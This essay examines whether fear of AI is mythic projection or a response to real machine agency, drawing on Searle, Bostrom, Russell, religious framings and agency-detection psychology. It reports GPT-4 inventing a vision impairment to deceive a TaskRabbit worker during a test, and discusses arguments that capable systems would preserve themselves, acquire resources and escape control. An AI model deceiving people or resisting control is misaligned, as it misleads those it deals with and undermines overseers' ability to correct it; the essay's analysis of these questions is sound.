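# Is the fear of AI a myth? Gods, demons and the question of machine agency

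## The two claims and the fears they are about

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think that it could one day escape human control and do enormous harm, perhaps even kill everyone. Their critics answer that this fear treats a machine as if it were a person. The American philosopher John Searle made that argument most plainly in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014. One of the two books he reviewed was *Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, warned about machines far more intelligent than their makers. Searle wrote that the prospect of such computers killing us "all by themselves" was "not a real danger", because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He argued that a malicious motive has to be conscious to be real. Hibbard (2014) quoted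 this verdict in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* and objected that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious.

In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligent AI without malice is told to make as many paper clips as possible, and it ends up turning all available matter, including people, into paper clips or machinery for making them. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls hearing such ideas a decade ago from a small group of believers and says he never believed them. These ideas are no longer fringe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, resigned in protest at its approach to superintelligence and put the chance that AI kills us all at about 10 per cent. Newspapers in several countries covered the story. Prospect's *We’re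 all going to die, but not from AI* replied that the industry was setting the terms of the debate, helped by a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines.

### Where the fear comes from, and what the machine is

The critics make two claims, often together. The projection claim is that the fear of AI comes from human stories and habits of mind, not from the machines. The no-agency claim is that machines have no goals of their own, so it makes no sense to fear what they might do on their own. A historian or a psychologist could test the projection claim without studying the machines, but the no-agency claim depends on how the machines work and on what "agency" means.

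Projection is attributing to a thing a mind, will or power that comes from the observer and not from the thing. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, such as wishes or feelings, to something that is not human. (AI is a peculiar case of it, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), because people who treat an AI system as if it had a mind also act on what it suggests.)

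The projection claim has several versions. The Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020) gives a psychological version based on the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend. In this account, people find a thinking lump of matter so unsettling that they credit it with an immaterial mind, then mistake their own fright for a threat from the golem. *Between Fear and Desire, the Monster Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) draws on the study of monsters to suggest that the fear of a rogue AI often reflects fear of our own destructive capabilities. Both accounts could be right regardless of what is inside the machine.

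Other writers go straight on to claim that AI has no agency. *Lemoine Syndrome*, a post on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's blog, argues that people who fear AI will "want" to avoid being unplugged are projecting their own evolved habit of reading minds, and that AI does not want anything. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes both claims at greater length and gives examples. In one, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, failed a captcha (a puzzle websites use to check that a visitor is human), hired a person through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it, and claimed a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. According to the transcripts of the test, however, researchers at the Alignment Research Center had instructed the model to hire a human and had given it a TaskRabbit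 account, a false name and a credit card. They also dealt with the worker on its behalf and prompted it when it lost track of the task.

This is rather good evidence about storytelling, though it points less to Harari's imagination than one might expect. His version closely follows the one OpenAI published, which left out the prompts and the human help, and which Quanta Magazine suspects was advertising. The evidence about the machine is weaker. People set the goal, but the essay acknowledges that GPT-4 made up the bad eyesight, and explains this as a statistically likely thing for a "Mary Brown" who cannot solve a captcha to write. How the story spread cannot settle whether a system that comes up with a useful falsehood on the way to somebody else's goal counts as an agent.

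Either claim can in fact be true while the other is false. Take a village that fears the bears in its forest because its legends make them the ghosts of murdered men. The fear comes from the legend, so the projection claim is true of that village. The bears are agents all the same: they hunt, defend their cubs and find a way round a fence. Now the reverse. In 2012 faulty code in the trading algorithms of Knight Capital, an American financial firm, made millions of automated trading decisions in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million before tax. Nobody supposes that the code wanted anything. Yet a trader who has feared such programs ever since got the fear from the accounts, and no myth came into it. (Both the bears and the bad trades come from MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply to Searle from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies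 the risks of advanced AI. The ghosts are an addition. MIRI's own point about bears is that nobody needs to know whether they are conscious in order to predict what they will do.)

The bears also show why the word "projection" should be used carefully. Projecting a trait onto something means attributing to it a trait it doesn't have. Anyone who calls the whole fear of AI a projection has therefore already assumed the no-agency claim, and can't use the projection as evidence for it. It is safer to consider each trait separately, since the villagers projected the ghost and the grudge onto the bears but were right about the hunting.

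Published writers draw the same distinction. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom MIRI quotes, accuses prophets of AI doom of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". But he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and he can easily imagine superhuman machines that have it. Ned O'Gorman, a scholar of communication writing in The Hedgehog Review (2014), accepts Searle's view that computers have no "psychological reality" but is still worried because people already behave as though computers believed and desired things, which he thinks is the greater danger. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds one social pattern behind predictions of technological doom from nuclear war to overpopulation, but concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs its own evaluation.

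### From a language model to an agent

The machines now in dispute are mostly language models, which did not exist in anything like their present form when Searle wrote. A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a stretch of text. It produces answers, essays or computer code by adding a word and repeating the step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. They run enormous quantities of text through a network of simple connected units, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the output is wrong. This pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they do not, often using human ratings. The model's behaviour therefore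 comes from training rather than from rules written by hand, and developers cannot fully predict it.

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, known as scaffolding, that gives it tools and a memory and runs it in a loop. A user states a goal in ordinary words, and the model produces a next step, such as an instruction to open a web page or run a program. The scaffolding executes the instruction and returns the result to the model as new text. This repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. Stored notes keep important details available for much later steps. The model's text can therefore lead to a purchase or a change to a company's code. In the captcha test, GPT-4 was a makeshift agent of this kind, with researchers doing some of the scaffolding's work by hand.

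Whether such a loop has agency depends on how strictly agency is defined. A system has minimal agency if it steers towards an outcome and adjusts when obstacles appear, whether or not it feels anything. It has full agency if it acts from motives, reasons or needs of its own, and authors disagree on whether this requires consciousness, life or responsibility.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, relies on something close to the minimal sense. Its agents are goal-oriented in that their complex behavior tends to bring about particular states of affairs. The paper does not claim that they want to reach their goals, fear failing or enjoy succeeding. Searle was denying full agency, as is the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who told Quanta Magazine that an AI could care about its survival only if it had a body with its own upkeep at stake. Denying minimal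 agency as well would be a much bolder claim, and it is not clear that Searle meant to make it. He granted in the same review that a "totally nonconscious" computer can fly airplanes, drive cars and win at chess.

### Malice, indifference, accident and human use

How much the no-agency claim can comfort a person depends on what that person fears. People use "fear of AI" for at least four different fears, which rest on very different assumptions about the machine.

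The fear of malice is that a machine will wish us harm, perhaps because it resents its servitude or hates its makers, and will act on that wish. Films about robot uprisings depict this fear, and Searle responded to it. He spoke of "a maliciously motivated superintelligence" and insisted that the malice would have to be real. If machines cannot have motives of their own, they cannot wish anyone harm, and this fear is unfounded.

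The fear of indifference is that a machine will harm us in pursuing its goal, without any ill will. The paper-clip AI harms people only because they are made of matter it can use. In a passage that MIRI quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains how an ordinary goal could go so wrong. When a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values if doing so gains even a little more of what the objective measures. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. For example, a very capable system told to get a car to the airport as fast as possible may endanger pedestrians, because its objective doesn't include their safety.

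Russell adds that any sufficiently capable system will tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, because doing so helps with whatever task it has. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disagrees. She told Quanta Magazine that a person sent for a cup of coffee does not start by trying to accumulate all the resources in the world, and she sees no good reason to assume that an intelligent machine would. Her objection is about how intelligent systems choose means to ends, so whether it holds does not depend on whether machines are conscious.

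The no-agency claim is relevant to the fear of indifference, because that fear requires an AI that pursues goals. It is an open question whether minimal agency is enough. Bostrom thought it was, and wrote that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" was irrelevant to his concerns. Häggström's *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* makes a similar reply to Searle. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* disagrees, holding that whether an AI really wants anything affects what one should predict it will do.

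In an accident, the machine fails and the harm serves no goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI agent running a power grid that doesn't know a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. Knight Capital's trades are also most naturally read as an accident, although MIRI cites them in support of Bostrom. The line between accident and indifference is not sharp, but a rough test is to put an obstacle in the system's way. Faulty code repeats itself or crashes, whereas a system that is pursuing a goal tries another route.

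The last fear, human use, is that people will harm other people with the machine, as when a hacker turns an AI system on critical infrastructure. Searle did not dispute this fear, which is a large exception to his position that computers are not a danger. He wrote that it is easy to imagine that a conscious mind might program robots "to kill every recognizable human in sight". Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, writes that, on Searle's view, computers pose no danger except insofar as people misuse them, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

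The claim that AI has no agency bears only on fears of malice and indifference, because an accident doesn't require an agent, and when people use AI to do harm, they are the agents. Mitchell has doubts about machine motives, but she told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

Safety researchers usually classify the risks differently. Shah and colleagues sort them by which actor, if any, has bad intent, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Their "misalignment" covers both malice and indifference, because it includes any case where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend (on what they admit is a very expansive notion of knowing). Their structural risks fit none of the four fears. These harms arise from interactions among many people, organisations and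 AI systems, where no single one is at fault, and they do not require a machine with a will either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability, and so puts indifference and accident in the same category.

Many of the published risks of AI do not depend on machine agency. The March 2026 version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The frameworks attribute 42 per cent of the risks to a decision or action of an AI system and 38 per cent to human decisions, and the rest are mixed or unclear. The risks attributed to human decisions would remain even if Searle were right about everything. Some of the risks attributed to AI systems do not presuppose agency either, because a plain failure of the system also counts as its action. Only one of the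 repository's 24 subdomains is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". But these percentages are counts of entries in lists, and the repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so an entry on toxic content counts as much as one on the end of humanity.

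## The stories: made servants, idols, demons and judges

The stories people apply to AI differ a great deal over which characters have a will. Critics who say that people project a will onto AI usually refer to such stories. They say people once told of a clay servant that ran wild or a demon that broke out of its circle, and now see the same will in a computer program. But in several of the stories the made thing wants nothing, and the people around it have all the desires and make all the mistakes.

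### Servants that do exactly what they are told

In the best-known version of the golem legend, Rabbi Loew of Prague, who died in 1609, shapes a man out of clay and brings it to life by writing the name of God (or, in other versions, the Hebrew word for truth) on its forehead. The golem serves its maker until it gets out of control. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, referred to the legend in the title of his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) and called the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague".

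Wiener's worry about the old tales was literal obedience, not rebellion. He grouped the golem with three other stories in which magic goes wrong. In Goethe's ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy enchants a broom to carry water, forgets the word that stops it and chops it in half, but then both halves carry water. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a couple wish on a charm for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. The third was *The Fisherman and the Jinni*, from the *Thousand and One Nights*. Wiener explained that magic is "singularly literal-minded" and grants what people ask for, even when they meant something else. He expected the same of automation, especially of machines that learn. If you set a machine to win a war game by some conventional definition of victory, he wrote, it will pursue victory even if that means exterminating your own side, unless the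 definition includes your side's survival.

This is recognisably the fear of indifference, fifty years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The broom bears the apprentice no grudge. It barely has minimal agency, since it keeps carrying water into a flooded house, and the only wish in the story is the apprentice's, to get out of a chore. Rudyard Kipling's poem *The Secret of the Machines* expresses much the same fear. Its machines can talk, but they tell their owners that they cannot love, pity or forgive, and that a mistake in handling them is deadly.

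The jinni fits Wiener's list less well because he has a malicious will of his own. In the original tale, he has vowed to kill whoever lets him out, and the fisherman survives by tricking him back into the jar. So a person who compares AI to a genie could have one of two fears, that a machine will follow a badly worded wish to the letter or that it will be like a captive that wants to harm whoever frees it.

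Allen Newell, who co-created two of the earliest AI programs, thought that Wiener and others had exaggerated the danger and overstated how rigidly machines decide. He hoped that computers would let us build an "enchanted land". Newell has a point, at least about today's systems, because a language model, unlike an enchanted broom, usually gets the gist of a loosely worded request. But Wiener's problem also arises earlier, in training, because an output that earns a reward is not always what the developers meant. Whoever is right, the argument is about engineering and doesn't depend on whether the machine has a soul.

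The golem's history also weakens the idea that the fear began in myth. Brian Lancaster, a scholar of Jewish mysticism, argues that the golem of the early stories was neither a slave nor a danger, and that both elements appeared later, as attitudes to modern science changed. If he is right, anxiety about science entered the legend before the legend could influence fears of AI. It is also unclear how much the legend influenced the people who built AI. Marvin Minsky and Joel Moses, two of the field's pioneers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the historian Pamela McCorduck that they were descendants of Rabbi Loew by family tradition, but doubted that this had made much difference.

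### Builders who reach too high

Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humans, and Zeus chains him to a rock for it. In Genesis, the people of Babel start building a tower to reach the heavens, and God confuses their language so that they cannot finish it. The gods and humans in these stories have strong wills, but the fire and the tower have none, so someone who calls AI Promethean is describing the people who make it.

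In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), subtitled *The Modern Prometheus*, the made thing does have a will. The creature is lonely, hates the maker who deserted him, and kills. Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer, called the fear of humanlike machines the "Frankenstein complex". Of all the old stories, *Frankenstein* comes closest to what Searle attacked, because the creature's malice is conscious and his own. But the novel is also about a reckless scientist, and someone who invokes it to complain about reckless scientists is not attributing will or malice to the machine.

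Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal papal letter on church teaching, concerns the protection of the human person in the time of AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on capital and labour. The encyclical compares AI with the Tower of Babel, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, which also quotes the pope on the risk of a future that excludes God and treats other people as a means. He calls this "an ancient and ever-new temptation that today takes on a technical guise", and in this passage humans are the ones being tempted.

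The day after the encyclical came out, Gerrit Gong, an apostle of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, addressed a summit on AI ethics in Athens. Church News' *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith in an AI future* (2026) compares his address with the encyclical and finds that they broadly agree, including that AI cannot be the arbiter of value. Gong asked AI's creators to give it a "moral compass", which sounds like a wish for a machine with a character, but he said that "we, and not any technology" must take responsibility for the future.

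Religious language about a technology does not show that the speaker thinks the technology has a mind. Mint recalls that in 1945 the New York Times, borrowing from the Old Testament, wrote that the atomic bomb had "sowed the whirlwind". Nobody at the newspaper thought that the bomb wanted anything, but it was still sensible to fear it. Whether a mythic framing (describing a technology through an old story) projects agency depends on the plot, and plots about servants who take orders literally or builders who overreach mostly do not.

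### Idols and the people who bow to them

The idol is the extreme case, because the texts about it are meant to show that it has no power. Psalm 115 mocks idols that have mouths but cannot speak, and eyes but cannot see. Isaiah describes a man who burns half a log to cook his dinner and bows down to the other half. The worshipper is at fault for crediting a piece of wood with a power it does not have.

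That is a projection argument, and it is about 2,500 years old. A believer who calls AI an idol therefore agrees, or nearly agrees, that AI has no agency, but still warns against it because of the harm people do once they trust a thing that cannot deserve trust. Wiener shared this worry. He wrote of "gadget worshippers", powerful men who are impatient with undependable human beings and delighted to find in the machine a subordinate that never talks back.

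Much of what churches published in 2025 and 2026 follows the same lines, whether or not they use the word "idol". Yaffee (2026), in *No machine bears the image of God*, reported that the Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions was reminding believers that AI is a tool and does not supersede faith in God or the Bible. Swiss Catholic bishops and other Swiss Christian leaders, in guidelines described in The Pillar's *Concern for humanity, relationships drives Swiss religious leaders’ AI guidelines*, rejected stories of "salvation" and of "doom" alike. They located the deepest danger of the AI age in people who give up their freedom and responsibility, out of resignation or convenience, more than in machines that can do too much. (The Pillar ran the guidelines through several AI detectors, which indicated a good deal of AI involvement. A representative of the bishops confirmed that they had used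 AI on purpose, for research, editing and translation, and said that people had kept the judgement and the responsibility.)

According to Mint, even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he was very uncomfortable with people ascribing "religious force" to AI models or surrendering human judgement to them, and called this a real safety issue. He was distancing his company from a New York Times report that Anthropic had unsuccessfully lobbied the Vatican to change its view on whether AI could be conscious.

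The National Association of Evangelicals, a large American Protestant body, issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026, Mint reports. The association's case for AI policy starts from Genesis. It tells its members that because God made every human being in his image, the development, use and regulation of AI must uphold human dignity. When Congress considered barring states from regulating AI, the association objected that AI, like any technology, can serve good or evil purposes, and can have unintended consequences even when the purpose is good. Its president, Kim (2026), wrote in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* that "we must shape AI before it shapes us". This need not mean that AI is an agent, since rivers and roads also shape people. Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), from Southern Baptist leaders, holds that technology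 is not morally neutral, but that people are still responsible for how they develop and use it.

Ordinary believers also seem to see AI as both a tool and a danger. Outreach Magazine's *Evangelicals View AI with Cautious Optimism, New Study Reveals* reports on a survey of 1,039 evangelicals by Infinity Concepts and Grey Matter Research. The vast majority called AI simply a tool, but about seven in ten also called it dangerous, and 38 per cent viewed it negatively, against 25 per cent who viewed it positively. "Dangerous" can cover anything from lost jobs to human extinction, so the survey does not measure how many fear a machine takeover. The results do suggest that people can fear AI without believing it has a will.

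In an open letter to President Trump, about a dozen evangelical leaders were optimistic about AI but acknowledged the dangers of "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that no one knows how to control", as quoted by The Christian Post. They credit the machine with much more than the pope or the Alabama Baptists do. Their phrase contains no myth, and a secular safety researcher could have written it. One signatory, Johnnie Moore, also signed the October 2025 joint statement covered in Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, so he presumably thinks control is still possible.

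### Demons and the Antichrist

A demon does have purposes of its own. In October 2014, the month of Searle's review, Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon". He then described the man in the stories who has his pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, but is wrong. This is probably the well-known remark about AI that best fits the projection claim, because a demon is a hostile mind. But Musk also blamed the summoner, so his remark can be read as a warning about overconfidence, with the demon standing for any powerful thing that does not obey.

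An essay from HIIG, the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, interprets the demon as a reflection of our own dark impulses, much as *Between Fear and Desire* interprets the rogue AI. The essay draws on the French critic Roland Barthes, who argued that when a thing becomes a myth, people forget how it was made. This seems right about demons, and it seems a stronger objection to Musk's image of summoning one than the charge of anthropomorphism. A sorcerer calls up a demon whose character is already formed, whereas companies make AI systems and choose their training data and rewards.

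The Antichrist, the enemy of God whom Christ defeats at the end of the world, allows for more variety. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet quotes several American pastors who connect AI with the end times, among them Philip Anthony Mitchell, Greg Laurie and Mike Signorelli. All of them accept that people can use AI for good. Their warning is that the Antichrist may use it to trick people into worshipping him, and in that version AI is an instrument and the will belongs to somebody else. Other Christians identify AI with the "second beast" of the Book of Revelation, a false prophet who leads humanity to worship the Antichrist, or with the Antichrist himself. Those readings do make the machine an agent, and a wicked one. (Revelation even has a talking idol, an image of the first beast, but it speaks only because the second beast gives it breath.)

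A preacher can also attribute more to AI in a sermon than he believes. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, told his congregation that "AI wants to be God". Taken literally, this is a strong claim about a machine's motives. But in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Hutchinson hoped that AI would find cures for illnesses and agreed with Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead. He feared that someone would misuse AI's power, above all for surveillance. On this evidence, he mostly fears what people, or the Antichrist, would do with AI, and he meant "wants to be God" rhetorically.

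Jeffrey Pugh, a professor at Elon University in North Carolina, told Cumhuriyet that his grandmother had believed President Franklin Roosevelt was the Antichrist. During the Cold War the role passed to the Soviet Union, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 some Christians assigned it to Islam. Pugh thinks each age projects its fears onto the story of the end times. In this kind of projection the fear comes first and people then fit it to the story, which is the reverse of what the critics describe. Roosevelt and the Soviet leaders, like the bears in the village's forest, were also real agents.

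Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, turned the story against the people who fear AI. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and recordings reached the press. According to newspaper reports, Thiel argued that the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering the world safety under a global government that stops science. He named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as people of that type. In Thiel's account, the machine has no will, and the danger comes from those who would restrain it. His theology is as apocalyptic as Mitchell's but supports the opposite policy.

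### A judge from the future

The machine in Roko's basilisk has more of a will than those in most of these stories, and no religious author wrote it. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted the thought experiment on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI that Yudkowsky had founded. In outline, people will one day build a superintelligence that aims to do as much good as possible. The sooner it exists, the more lives it can save, so it would prefer people in the past to have worked harder on building it. It cannot act on the past, but if people in the past expect it to punish everyone who knew about it and did not help, they have a reason to help. The AI would therefore benefit from being the kind of machine that carries out such punishments, perhaps on simulated copies of people who have died. The threat reaches only those who have heard the argument, so readers named it after the basilisk,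 a monster that kills whoever looks at it.

The punishment is the weak step. Once the AI exists, it cannot change the past, so tormenting simulations would use computing power and gain nothing. The argument works only if the AI sticks to a policy because it would have been useful for people to expect it earlier, and if people today can predict that policy accurately enough to act on it. Nobody can predict a machine that does not exist in that much detail. An AI also has no reason to threaten people who would ignore the threat, and one can also imagine an AI that punishes those who helped. Yudkowsky argued that nobody gains from spreading an idea that would be harmful if it were true. He deleted the post and banned the subject for years, and the ban made the basilisk famous.

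The basilisk clearly resembles a judging god, since it knows who heard the message and did nothing, and it can punish them after death. But it isn't malicious, and its supposed cruelty follows from its goal of doing good. Roko arrived at it by working out, badly, what a very capable system with that goal would do, not by seeing human traits in a machine. Roko's argument assumes that the AI has goals and foresight but not that it has feelings, so Searle's point about conscious malice would not refute it, although the ordinary objections do.

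### Fear and fascination

A theological framing, which describes a technology as a god, demon or judge, may depend less on a story's plot than on a feeling. The German theologian Rudolf Otto described that feeling in *The Idea of the Holy* (1917). He called the core of religious experience the numinous and held that reason cannot capture it. The numinous combines two opposites, dread and attraction. The dread, which Otto called the *mysterium tremendum*, is of something "wholly other" that overwhelms us with its majesty and energy, and it differs from ordinary fear, such as the fear of a snarling dog. The attraction, the *fascinans*, is to a power that offers salvation.

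In 1998 Anne Foerst, who had been the resident theologian at MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that people feel both fear and fascination when they meet an intelligent machine. Her example was Cog, a robot with a humanlike torso, arms and head that Rodney Brooks and his colleagues had built at the lab. Mary Gerhart and Allan Russell objected that this sounded like Otto's account of meeting God, that Foerst had almost no evidence for it, and that nobody feels that way about R2-D2, the little robot in *Star Wars*.

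In *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, Geraci (2007), a historian of religion, accepted that the evidence was missing and looked for it in films. He argued that intelligent machines in films such as *Metropolis*, *Forbidden Planet*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* both promise salvation and threaten destruction, though R2-D2 is an exception. In *Terminator 2*, the only thing strong enough to save the hero is the same model of machine that once came to kill him. Unlike in Otto's account, Geraci noted, the machine's power to save never outweighs its threat in science fiction. He concluded that people have in many respects raised intelligent machines to divine status, and he later compared forecasts about AI with Christian apocalypses.

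Otto's account does not fit easily with the charge of anthropomorphism, though Geraci does not discuss it in these terms. Someone who anthropomorphises a machine takes it to be like us, while someone who feels Otto's dread takes it to be beyond human categories. Both may be wrong about the machine, but they are making different mistakes, and a critic who accuses fearful people of treating AI as both a person and a god should say which mistake they are making. Agency enters Otto's account mainly through what he calls energy, the sense that the Holy acts in human lives and directs history, and people can feel awe at sheer size or power without that sense.

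The films Geraci discusses differ on whether the machines have a will of their own. In *Forbidden Planet*, a vanished people called the Krel had a technology that turned any wish into matter, and it wiped them out because it also carried out their unconscious hatreds. It worked like Wiener's literal-minded magic, and the hatred was the Krel's. In *The Terminator*, the machines do intend to exterminate humanity. *Metropolis* (1927) comes very close to portraying projection. A worker collapses from exhaustion, the machine he was tending fails, and people die. Freder, a rich young man who is watching, has a vision of the machine as the god Moloch, devouring human sacrifices. Freder imagined the god in what was an industrial accident, but the people who ran the city were still sacrificing workers to the machine.

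Films are limited evidence for Foerst's claim, as Geraci partly concedes when he says that he does not mean to generalise to all science fiction. He picked the films, and a director who wants to sell tickets has good reasons to make a robot both alluring and terrifying. The best testimony about real machines that he mentions comes from Brooks, who wrote about both unsettling and engaging sides of Cog and its "little sister" Kismet, but Brooks had worked on these robots himself. To find out whether other people react to a real machine in this way, and whether they see a mind in it when they do, researchers have to put people in front of one and ask them.

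## Why people see agents, and whether that explains the fear

Philosophers suspected that people see minds where there are none long before psychologists could test the idea. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *The Natural History of Religion* (1757) that the first religions grew out of worry about food, health and death rather than wonder at the order of nature. These depended on causes that people did not understand. An unknown cause is hard to think about and impossible to bargain with, so people imagined somebody behind it. Hume attributed this to a "universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves", which also leads us to see faces in the moon and armies in the clouds.

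In Hume's account, fear comes first and leads people to imagine an agent. Critics of the fear of AI mostly argue that people first see an agent in the machine and then fear it as a result. If the critics are right, people would calm down once they stopped seeing a mind in AI. If Hume's account applies to AI, they would still be uneasy about their jobs, or about a technology they cannot understand, but would no longer imagine an agent behind that unease.

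In *The Essence of Christianity* (1841), the German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach argued that God is human nature itself, with its reason, will and love freed from their limits and worshipped as another being. Hume explains why people believe in gods at all, and Feuerbach adds an explanation of why those gods resemble people. Pinker's complaint that prophets of doom give machines the psychology of an alpha male descends from Feuerbach's theory. But Feuerbach thought believers projected what they most admired in themselves, so his theory doesn't obviously explain why anyone would project a killer.

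### A rustle in the grass

The American anthropologist Stewart Guthrie gave an evolutionary explanation for the tendency Hume described in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993). As *Religion and Morality* sets out the reasoning, mistaking a predator for a tree rustling in the wind was far worse for our ancestors than mistaking the tree for a predator, so natural selection should have favoured minds that err on the side of seeing agents. The psychologist Justin Barrett called the supposed mechanism the hyperactive agency detection device. Some researchers apply the idea only to perception, as when people see animals in the stars. Others extend it to events, as when a person who finds no physical cause for a run of bad luck concludes that somebody caused it.

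The argument rests on a rule about the cost of errors. Let p be the probability that a rustle in the grass is a lion. Someone who ignores the rustle pays for it only if there is a lion, so on average ignoring it costs p × (cost of a miss). Someone who runs away has wasted the effort if there is no lion, which on average costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Running is the better bet when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

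Running is therefore the better choice when p, the probability that the rustle is a lion, exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed lion. If meeting the lion does 100 units of harm and a needless sprint does 1, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. At a probability of 2 per cent, ignoring the rustle does 2 units of harm on average and running does 0.98. An animal that always runs from rustles right at the threshold will flee from the wind about a hundred times for every lion, and on average it will do no worse than if it had ignored them all.

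The rule justifies caution but not belief. At a 2 per cent chance of danger, a sensible ancestor runs while thinking that the noise is almost certainly the wind. Guthrie and Barrett must also explain belief, because a religion requires people who believe in the hidden agent. Some biologists doubt that evolution would have produced the belief at all, because an animal that bolts at a noise by reflex gets away sooner than one that first works out who made it.

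Many people who warn about AI are also being cautious about something they do not expect. Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, was warning about an outcome to which he gave only a 10 per cent chance. We can explain his warning without assuming an overactive agency detector. But the rule's result depends on the numbers put into it, and jumping at rustles makes sense only because a sprint does little harm. If the harm from heeding the alarm were 50 instead of 1, perhaps because it delayed useful medicines, the threshold would rise from 1 per cent to 33 per cent. A person who saw agents too readily would also set p too high.

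Tests of the detection theory have mostly failed to support it. *I see moving people* used point-light displays, in which a few moving dots mark the joints of a walking body, and hid them among other dots. If ambiguity triggers an oversensitive detector, people should report more walkers that are not there as the display gets noisier. Instead, noise consistently made them more likely to miss a walker that was there. People with stronger supernatural beliefs were no more inclined to report a walker. Earlier results were mixed. Michiel van Elk reported in 2013 that believers in the paranormal were more prone than sceptics to see illusory agents, but several later studies found weak effects or none.

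A defender of the theory could reply that missing a walker made of dots does no harm, so the theory gives people in a laboratory no reason to be jumpy. That is fair, but it reduces the device to a mind that adjusts its caution to the stakes, which is less distinctive. Expectations did affect what people detected in the dots. That fits an older finding in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, where people led to expect letters or faces in images of pure noise reported seeing them more than a third of the time. If expectation has this much influence, stories about AI may affect what people see in it more than an instinct for detecting predators does.

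### From moving triangles to talking machines

Unlike a rustle, a language model leaves little doubt that something is there, because it answers in full sentences, which until recently only people did. Here it makes more sense to ask how people interpret it than how they detect it.

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published the classic experiment on this in 1944. They showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle move in and around a box with a door. They asked 34 of the students simply to write down what happened. Only one described the film in geometrical terms, and nearly all the others wrote about people who chased each other, fought and hid.

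*The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations*, like much of the literature, takes Heider and Simmel's film as evidence that people lean strongly towards seeing intentional agency in ambiguous scenes. The film may not support so strong a conclusion. Heider and Simmel animated it themselves, and when one shape follows another around a box, "chasing" is the shortest accurate word for it. There is also no sign that the students believed the triangles had feelings, and none of them came away afraid of the shapes. They used the language of persons because it was the handiest description.

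In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory, which psychologists still use, of when people think of a thing as human rather than just describing it that way for convenience. The theory has three factors. First, people know human minds better than any other kind, so they reason about an unfamiliar thing as if it were human until they learn enough to correct themselves. Second, people want to predict and control their surroundings, so they are more inclined to look for intentions in a gadget that behaves erratically than in one that works. Third, people need company, so a lonely person has more reason to find a companion in a pet or a machine.

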